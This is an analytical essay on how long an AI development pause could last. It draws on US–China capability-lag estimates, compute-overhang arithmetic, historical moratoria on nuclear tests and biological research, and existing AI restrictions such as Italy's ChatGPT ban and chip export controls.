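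The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), borrows a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that the model completes the task is

1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. CAISI compares the abilities of the best American and Chinese models over time.

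### Why estimates for the same model differ

CAISI used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. CAISI notes that on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models released only two months earlier. In its technical paper, DeepSeek estimated the lag at three to six months, according to CFR, the American foreign-policy think tank.

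In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on hacking. On short tasks, it matched a model released five months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it did worse than a model that was released seven months before it and was not the best of its time.

| Estimate | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
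|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek chose, as CAISI reads them | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek's technical paper | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, tests in five fields | about 8 months |

Much of the variation depends on whether developers could see the tests in advance. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 81 per cent. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

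Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains why public test scores make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Many companies buy training data for whichever tests they are behind on, and a high ranking directly affects some Chinese companies' share prices. American companies do this too, but a follower that needs to look level with the leader has more reason to.

CAISI's figure of eight months is better evidence than DeepSeek's figure of two. CAISI could have the opposite bias, since it belongs to a government that wants to be ahead, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were private.

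Percentages are a worse measure of the lead than any of these. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a summary on an investment site, gives a similar figure of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index, and the scores behind it. On Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese model had 1,464. The zero on that scale is arbitrary, so the percentage is meaningless. The 39-point difference means that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time, but it doesn't show how many months apart the models are.

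### The leads in 2026

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. More recent figures are close to that average. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, to be about as capable as an American model from the previous December. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months.

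Researchers disagree about whether the lag is growing. In hacking, AISI found that open models were 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed, but this looks overstated. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted the results that Moonshot itself had published. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30 of 35 tests, but it beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

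American companies are much closer to each other. In Epoch's scores for the spring of 2026, Google's best released model was 2.7 points behind OpenAI's, Anthropic's was 3.2 behind and Meta's was 4.2 behind. At 14 points a year, those gaps equal two to four months, though this conversion is not Epoch's. The margins of error overlap, so even the order is uncertain. Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it had not released to the public.

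Amodei gave his own estimate of these leads in November 2026 to show that a six-week delay at Anthropic was substantial. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The measurements support his estimate of the gap between American companies. Most measurements of the lead over China fall near the bottom of his range, so a planner who counted on 12 months would be relying on a lead that the United States has seldom had.

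### How long one side could stop

How long the leader could pause depends on how long the follower would take to catch up rather than how far behind it is now. As in Gan's example, catching up takes longer if the follower has been copying the leader.

Developers can copy a stronger model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

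Suppose that the two sides had been moving at the same steady speed before the leader stopped, and let r be the ratio of the follower's copied progress to its own. Gan's equation then gives

catch-up time = lag · (1 + r)/r · ln(1 + r)

The table applies this to three lags. The results are not Gan's, and they ignore any growth in the follower's research capacity.

| Lag when the leader stops | No copying | Half of progress copied | 81% copied, as Gan assumes |
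|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (two American companies) | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 6.5 months (80,000 Hours, China) | 6.5 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 8 months (CAISI, China) | 8 months | 11 months | 16 months |

The only estimate of how much copying matters is indirect. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that this advantage would produce a lead of about 13 months if Chinese companies did not distil American models, and that distillation removes about half of that lead. This makes the middle column more believable than the other two, though it doesn't establish that half of China's progress is copied.

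On these figures, a single American company could stop for two to four months before an American rival caught up. If every American company stopped, the country's lead over China would probably last between seven months and a year. Both pauses are far shorter than the recommended 3.2 years that Bostrom's formula gives for a system whose risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year.

Several things could make the real time longer or shorter. Companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves, as Epoch points out, so the American lead may be larger than the scores suggest. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation before they pause, the lead will grow, but the pause will also interrupt less copying. If someone stole the leader's model, the lead would end at once.

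Pausing until the rival catches up would also use the entire lead, and no government is likely to agree to that. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of China rests largely on advantages that would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into AI without more advanced chips. If Qian is right, a longer lead would not by itself make Americans more willing to slow down.

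### What builds up while training stops

A joint pause removes the problem of rivals catching up, but everyone may move faster when it ends (the overhang). If governments forbid the training of stronger models for two years and restrict nothing else, chip factories keep running, and companies install the chips to serve customers with existing models. Researchers keep looking for better training methods in small experiments, and users and specialists keep producing data. When the ban ends, developers can use the added chips, methods and data to train the first new model.

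If computing power doubles every six months, developers end a two-year pause with 16 times as much. Gan assumes that the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power, so research at the same level of capability would be four times as fast after the pause as before.

In Gan's scenario, developers at full speed reach AI that surpasses human experts in 18 months. The table shows what happens if they first pause for 24 months. The figures come from Gan's equations but do not appear in the paper.

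| Computing power during the pause | Speed of research when it ends | Time then needed for the 18 months of work | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 4 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 2 times | 11.2 months | 17.2 months |
| Does not grow | unchanged | 18 months | 24 months |

In the top row, a two-year pause gives safety researchers 24 more months with the weaker systems but loses them 11.5 months they would have spent studying the stronger ones. If research on the finished system is far more useful, as Bostrom thinks, this is a poor exchange. Better algorithms, which the table leaves out, would shorten the remaining work further.

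The Institute for Progress figure is a rough check on the calculation. A two-year pause would leave developers with 16 times their former computing power, which is also the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. The institute estimates that this ratio is worth about 13 months of progress without distillation, and in the top row the extra computing power saves 11.5 months. The agreement is encouraging, though a gap between two countries may not be a good guide to how one industry changes over time.

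The six-month doubling is at the fast end of current estimates. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. Part of that growth came from companies devoting more of their chips to a single model, and that part would not accumulate during a pause. The total stock of AI chips is a better measure of what would. Epoch estimated in January 2026 that this stock was growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that rate, developers would have 11 times as much computing power after two years and, by the square-root rule, research would be 3.3 times as fast.

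The square root is much less certain than the growth rate, because nobody has measured it well. With 16 times as much computing power, research would be 2.5 times as fast if its speed grew only with the cube root of computing power, and 16 times as fast if it grew in proportion.

### Why a fixed limit on computing power weakens

Better algorithms also undermine a pause while it is still in force, because developers learn to train stronger models within a fixed legal limit on computation. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which scored 126 when it appeared in March 2023. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly a quarter as many, to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 in January 2026. If a law passed in 2023 had forbidden training runs larger than GPT-4's in order to prevent stronger models, it would still have allowed Kimi K2.5.

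Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. Their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, a difference that compounds to a very large one over several years. The table applies these rates to the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Scher and colleagues' figure of a threefold improvement each year is close to the middle row.

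| Time for the required computing power to halve | What a legal run could match after 5 years, in today's operations |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 months | 4 × 10²⁷ |

Epoch roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After five years under the treaty's limit, the slowest rate of progress would leave developers well short of the equivalent of a GPT-5-sized run with today's methods. The fastest rate would let them do the equivalent of about 60 such runs.

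As hardware gets cheaper, more people can afford to break a limit, even though what the limit allows stays the same. The price of computation has halved every two to three years. If it halves every two and a half years while algorithms improve at Ho's central rate, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $140,000 in five years. At that price, inspectors would have to watch universities and small companies as well as a few giant data centres.

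These rates would probably slow during a pause. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues re-examined the gains made from 2012 to 2023. Ho's estimate implies that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over that period. But when Gundlach's team tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates for the others, they could explain less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the model, above all the transformer design behind today's language models. If developers can't train large models, they get less from such methods and may not discover the next one.

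Kimi K2.5's efficiency may also come partly from distillation, and a global halt would leave no newer, stronger model to distill from. Past rates of progress are therefore probably higher than we would see if everyone obeyed a strict limit. They are a better guide to a partial pause, in which someone is still training large models and others can copy the results.

A limit on pretraining alone, the first and once the largest stage of building a model, would also miss most of the work that matters. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing power. The share for pretraining fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026, while the share for later training rose from about 5 per cent to 55.

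### Whether progress jumps when a pause ends

Even a large overhang does not have to produce a jump. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for other technologies in which progress had stalled while the inputs kept improving, and had then jumped back to the old trend. He found no clear example, which is mild evidence against a jump in AI. But few technologies have had an input that grows severalfold each year, and hardly any have been held back by a rule that ended on a known date, so past technologies could easily be a poor guide to AI.

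Developers would also struggle to use everything at once. Engineers learn how to run a large training job by running slightly smaller ones, and a pause interrupts that practice. They might need several attempts to use 16 times as many chips well. Those attempts would spread the acceleration over months or years, which is less alarming than an overnight jump. In Gan's scenario, though, the developers still finish 18 months of work in 6.5 months.

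A more serious objection to the simple arithmetic is that a long pause would reduce investment. Companies buy chips partly because they expect better models to earn more money. If they expect a long pause, they will order fewer, and chip makers will postpone new factories. But this will take time, because data centres already under construction will probably open anyway and customers will still pay for existing models. Companies are therefore likely to accumulate nearly as much hardware during a short, unexpected pause as the arithmetic suggests, but much less per year during a long one. This makes Gan's table more reliable for the first year than for the second.

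Governments could prevent the overhang by including chips and algorithms in the pause. In Gan's scenario, freezing computing power lengthens the actual delay from 12.5 months to the full 24. It would also stop the response window from shrinking. But the agreement would have to be much broader. Chip makers that don't train frontier models would have to stop expanding, and governments would have to police research and publication to enforce limits on algorithms.

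A less drastic remedy is to let the hardware accumulate and restrict how quickly developers may use it after the pause. If the limit on training rises in steps, with time for tests at each level, no one can use two years' worth of chips on the first new model. This requires inspectors to stay on after the pause officially ends, and each government has to believe that its rival will keep to the limit when the unused capacity is largest.

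## Earlier moratoria on nuclear tests and biological research

In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 20 per cent, a 4 per cent chance that a pause becomes permanent cancels the gain from timing it perfectly. The only direct evidence about that chance comes from pauses that people have tried. The best-documented ones concern nuclear weapons and biology, and most lasted longer than their organisers intended.

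### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus would escape and infect people. Nobody had clear legal power to stop the work. But few laboratories could do it, many of the researchers knew one another, and American researchers depended heavily on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

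In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and *Science* published their open letter on 26 July. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, antibiotic resistance or genes from animal viruses. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, they also requested an NIH advisory committee and a conference, and got both. Less dangerous experiments continued, and Stanford applied for a patent on the technique that November.

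The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists had protested. This is hard to verify because nobody inspected the laboratories, but there are no well-known violations.

The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stronger containment for riskier experiments. The meeting led to the NIH's formal guidelines of 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. The NIH relaxed them over the following years as the feared harm did not appear.

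The people who lifted the moratorium also wanted to resume their experiments. That motive helped end the moratorium on time, but it would have been a poor safeguard against ending it too early. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied, and in July 1976 it asked Harvard and MIT to hold off the riskier experiments for three months. The council extended the halt, then lifted it in February 1977 after a panel of residents recommended allowing the work under extra rules.

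### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear weapons, so three governments could stop all testing. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban. He would then renew the halt a year at a time if an inspection system was working and wider disarmament talks were making progress.

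The talks were to begin on 31 October, ten weeks later. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how all three countries used the interval for last-minute tests. The Soviet Union then tested twice more in November. Eisenhower declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to the halt.

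When the year ran out, Eisenhower extended the halt by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Time reported. He let the extension lapse in December 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) called the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. None of the three countries tested again until September 1961, so a halt planned for 12 months lasted 34, the last 20 of them without an agreed term.

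Weapons work continued during the moratorium. In 1959 designers at the Los Alamos laboratory found that some bombs already in service might produce a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosives went off accidentally. *Hydronuclear Experiments*, by two of the laboratory's scientists (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), describes how colleagues investigated this with 35 secret experiments that used too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion. Eisenhower approved them on the understanding that none would release more energy than a pound of high explosive, and officials decided that they did not count as weapons tests.

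The Office of the Historian's *August 1961* lists a memorandum in which President Kennedy approved raising the limit on laboratory experiments to one ton, presumably of explosive force, which would be about 2,000 times the original limit. The first experiments had good safety reasons, but each government was deciding privately what its own promise allowed. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in 1960.

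Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided in July 1961 to end the moratorium. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, the physicist Andrei Sakharov was the only person at a Kremlin meeting to object openly. He argued that new tests would yield little technically and damage international security. Khrushchev was under pressure from his military, and a crisis over Berlin was growing. According to the summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), he told the Indian prime minister that the tests were a response to Western threats.

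American officials were also preparing for the halt to end. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 356 from Moscow, July 31* assumes that the United States would eventually resume testing, or at least free itself from the moratorium, and suggests how to limit the damage to world opinion. A week later the White House asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a standby plan. The Soviet Union resumed testing first, on 1 September.

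The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in two months, after many months of secret preparation, according to Kennedy's speech in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). Kennedy was justifying new American tests, so he had reason to stress Soviet deceit, but nobody can organise so many tests in a few weeks. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks of the first Soviet test, but planned to resume atmospheric testing only in late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had.

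Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. Thorn and Westervelt support this, reporting that less than a year into the moratorium, many of the people at Los Alamos who knew how to run tests had moved to other work. In Gan's model, a slow restart also makes an AI agreement break down sooner.

Averages calculated here from the Arms Control Association's yearly counts give a rough estimate of what the halt achieved. The United States and the Soviet Union together carried out an average of 62 tests a year from 1956 to 1958 and 61 a year from 1959 to 1962, a period that includes the moratorium. Testing had been roughly doubling every year, so without the halt the total might have been much higher. Still, within 16 months of the first Soviet test after the halt, the two countries had carried out enough tests to bring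 their average back to about its earlier level. Laboratories had kept designing weapons during the halt, so untested designs had accumulated, much as chips and algorithms might during an AI pause.

The broken moratorium also made the next agreement harder. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) refused to accept "an indefinite moratorium" again. Both sides wanted a full ban, but they disagreed about inspections. Burr and Montford report that Khrushchev would allow two or three a year on Soviet territory, while Kennedy, who had first asked for more, was willing to consider five or six. In August 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it let both countries keep improving their weapons through underground tests.

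### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the controversial kind makes a virus deadlier or more contagious. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such work so that governments and scientists could discuss it, but the halt lasted a year.

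The United States government imposed a broader pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It paid for much of the research, though it couldn't forbid it everywhere. The government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous to mammals when spread through the air, and it asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause had no end date and would last until the government adopted a new policy for reviewing such work.

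Officials could grant exemptions for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The director of the NIH, Francis Collins, later told the *New York Times* that the pause had at first stopped 21 projects and that the NIH had made exceptions for ten. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue, as could American grant holders whose work fell outside the definition of restricted research, which depended on how officials expected the work to change a virus. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a project in which EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, and its partners in Wuhan made hybrid bat coronaviruses. Critics still dispute that decision.

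An advisory board reported in May 2016, and in January 2017 the White House set out what a department's review process had to include before the department could lift the pause. The health department adopted such a process in December 2017, and the NIH resumed funding the same day, 38 months after the pause began. The pause ended when its stated condition was met, but officials had no deadline and so had little reason to hurry.

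The dispute returned after the Covid-19 pandemic. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. He gave officials 120 days to write the policy. They missed the deadline, so the suspension's end date passed without the policy that was meant to end it. He also told officials to find a way to govern research that received no federal money, which the 2014 pause had not covered.

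### Heritable genome editing since 2015

A person whose DNA was edited as an embryo can pass the changes to their descendants. The CRISPR editing technique, developed in 2012, made such edits so cheap that a fertility clinic with a skilled biologist could attempt them. National regulators can forbid embryo editing of this kind in their own countries, and many do, but no international body can forbid it.

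In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from a gene-edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad societal consensus that the use was appropriate. They set no date and named nobody to decide when these conditions had been met. Laboratory research on embryos continued, as did gene therapy that made changes patients would not pass on to their children.

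In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biologist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but not made them public. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

He Jiankui's experiment broke the restraint on creating gene-edited babies but did not end it. No other country had anything to gain by copying him, and most scientists reacted with disgust. In 2019, 18 researchers and ethicists, including Berg, proposed a formal moratorium in *Nature*, but governments did not adopt it. It would have lasted perhaps five years, after which each country could have made its own decision following public notice and debate. In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year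 moratorium. These companies sell treatments that patients don't pass on to their children, and another scandal over edited babies could damage their business. By the end of 2025, though, at least two American start-ups had announced plans to research embryo editing.

### Why some pauses outlast their deadlines

The table includes one pause not yet described. In 1992 the United States Congress halted nuclear testing for nine months, and successive presidents extended the halt.

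| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | until a conference | 7 months | the conference agreed on safety rules |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | 3 months | 7 months | the city adopted its own rules |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | 60 days | 12 months | the researchers declared it over |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | 12 months | 34 months | the Soviet Union resumed testing |
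| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | until a new policy | 38 months | the health department adopted the policy |
| American nuclear tests, from 1992 | 9 months | more than 30 years | still in force in 2025 |
| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | until safe and widely accepted | more than 10 years | still in force in 2025 |

Every pause with a fixed length lasted longer than planned. In Bostrom's 20 per cent example, the best delay is 3.2 years, and anything beyond 7.7 years is worse than no pause. If a 3.2-year pause overran by the same proportion as the nuclear moratorium, it would last nine years and do net harm. A six-month pause that lasted six times as long as planned, as the bird flu pause did, would last three years, which is close to the best length. People who expect a pause to overrun should therefore plan a shorter one.

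A deadline alone did little to end a pause. Eisenhower's halt to nuclear tests was supposed to lapse unless his conditions were met. They were not, but the halt continued for almost two years after its final deadline. Since the end of 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to implant edited embryos. The ban is part of the annual budget and expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the ban, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

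The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function pauses ended in an orderly way because someone had the standing to lift them and could tell when the condition had been met. Both times, the condition was a set of rules that the organisers could write themselves. Nobody can certify the "broad societal consensus" that is the condition for genome editing, and the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence has a very similar condition. The campaigners may want a condition that is hard to satisfy, but a government that intends a temporary pause should not copy it.

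The endless postponement that Bostrom worries about could happen in two ways. One is that people keep putting off an unpleasant step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch has an immediate downside of 10 and a later benefit of 15, and that people give half weight to anything that isn't immediate. Launching today looks bad, because the benefit counts for only 7.5, which is less than 10. Launching next year looks good, because both sides are halved and 7.5 is more than 5. So they schedule the launch for next year, but when next year comes, the downside is immediate again and they postpone again.

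The other way doesn't require any inconsistency, because each new cohort of decision-makers could have its own reasons to wait. In Bostrom's basic formula, however, this can't postpone a launch forever. If risk falls by a fifth each year, anyone with 60 years left to live, in any generation, should launch once it drops below 6.7 per cent. That threshold would rise if the same people stayed in charge and grew old. New cohorts keep it from rising, but the risk still reaches it eventually. The delay would be endless only if each cohort were also more cautious than the formula requires, for instance because it cared about future generations.

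The two longest pauses look more like the work of successive cohorts than of people dreading the next day, but a simpler explanation is that waiting meant giving up little. American laboratories learned to maintain their weapons with computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead of editing them. If waiting means giving up little and the original concern remains, extending a pause may be sensible. In Bostrom's models, waiting for superintelligence means giving up a lot, so decision-makers who agreed with him would be less patient than Congress has been about embryos.

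He also expects competition to prevent endless postponement, and the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 supports him. But its history suggests that fear of blame can prolong a pause, which he doesn't mention. Eisenhower and Kennedy both worried about how the world would judge the first country to resume testing, and this kept the moratorium going after its terms had lapsed. It ended when Khrushchev decided to accept the blame, because nothing else was sustaining it.

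By 2025, five of the seven pauses in the table had ended. If the other two count as permanent, the rate of permanent pauses is 29 per cent. That rate would be far too high for a planner who thinks the starting risk is 20 per cent, but acceptable to one who thinks it is 80 per cent.

The rate is not a real estimate, though, because people remember these cases for being dramatic or unusual. Nobody has a list of every time a laboratory, company or ministry quietly stopped something for a few months and then resumed, and including those pauses would lower the rate. Temporary halts that became ordinary prohibitions would raise it, but they are also missing because people stopped calling them moratoria. Even with a complete list, a planner would need about 74 pauses, all of which had ended, to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 4 per cent.

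AI companies also have more to lose from a pause than the biologists did. In 1974 no company sold a product made with recombinant DNA, and the gain-of-function pause at first stopped only 21 projects. AI companies already earn large revenues from the models that a pause would keep them from improving. That makes them more like the nuclear powers than like Berg's colleagues, but a prohibited training run would be harder to detect than a nuclear test because it produces no seismic waves. The scientists who met at Geneva in 1958 thought that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Even those posts could not have detected the months of preparation that let the Soviet Union carry out 40 tests as soon as it chose to.

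## Bans and restrictions already imposed on AI

Governments have already restricted AI to protect privacy, hold back a rival's military and reduce strain on the electricity grid. These restrictions can affect when superintelligence arrives, even though they weren't meant to delay it. They also show how users and developers respond when a government blocks them. The easiest restrictions to learn from are those that applied in one place but not in similar places.

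### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In March 2023 OpenAI discovered a fault that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and on 31 March OpenAI blocked visitors with Italian internet addresses. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for users to object to training on their data. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the decision came without warning. Because nobody had time to prepare, researchers could compare people in Italy with people in neighbouring countries, who kept their access.

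The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers because GitHub records the time of everything they do in public projects. The first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared the change in activity after the ban among 1,786 users in Italy with the change over the same days among 6,407 users in Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program on a given day was normally about 2.4 per cent. In Italy it fell by 1.2 percentage points on the first two working days of the ban, which the paper reports as a fall in output of around 50 per cent. But three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and neither did users who listed no organisation. The effect on releases had disappeared by the third working day.

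Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the programmers had lost time looking for ways around the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to a network that hides a user's location, was about 9 per cent higher over the week.

In June 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at the four working days before the ban and the four after it began. It found no overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on each of the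 first two working days of the ban. ChatGPT's faulty code may have been wasting their time, though Kreitmeir and Raschky concede that ChatGPT may simply have been distracting them.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for beginners. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Italian output fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban, and by 15.2 per cent among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. Their output was still about 8 per cent down in the month after ChatGPT returned, though this figure is only weakly significant.

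The short period Kreitmeir and Raschky studied can't fully explain the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that four days were too few to capture the way programmers work, but their own overall result hardly changes when they use only the first week of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure, whether a user did anything on a given day, doesn't seem to explain it either, since they got similar results by counting actions. The samples and comparison countries also differ, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. We don't yet know whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt beginners.

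The studies measure the effect of losing one product, because other AI tools, such as the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, remained available. Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that programmers switched to Copilot. Output fell by similar amounts in languages that it fully supported and in those it didn't.

Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in the Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could help with most performed about 9 per cent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed companies, after allowing for how similar European companies fared. Smaller and newer companies lost most, but the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. Losing ChatGPT for four weeks cannot explain a 9 per cent difference, because a share price reflects many years of expected profit and losing an entire month's profit should lower it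 by less than 1 per cent. Investors may have expected stricter rules to follow, and the exposed companies' shares did not recover in the two months after the service returned.

The later version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy published fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate.

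### From a national ban to a pause on training

Italy's ban took ChatGPT away from people who were already using it. A pause on training would leave today's products available and hold back better ones, so studies of the Italian ban provide little evidence about what people would lose in a training pause. They also can't show whether developers would comply with one, because OpenAI could keep training its next model in the United States throughout the ban.

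Italians could get round the ban because the model was still available in other countries. If all developers stopped training, a VPN would not help anyone reach a better model, because there wouldn't be one. The Italian experience is more relevant to a country that bans the deployment of a powerful system while its neighbours allow it. Many users there would probably have access within days.

Restrictions can also stop more than intended. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter under American export-control law that required a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could access Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, and some of the foreigners were working legally in the United States, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 1 July it restored international access to the more widely used model, with tighter safeguards.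 Using a private network could not get around the restriction, because Anthropic controlled the only copies of the models and had switched them off.

### Chip controls and the ways round them

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The stated purpose, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, was to stop China from using the technology to modernise its armed forces. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip that stayed within the limits. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes. A year after the first rules, American officials changed how they measured a chip's performance and extended the licence requirements to more than 40 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through intermediaries.

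The controls applied mainly at the moment of sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they depend on knowing who uses a chip afterwards, noticing when somebody diverts it through a third country, and preventing a forbidden buyer from renting it. The controls provide no way to do any of these.

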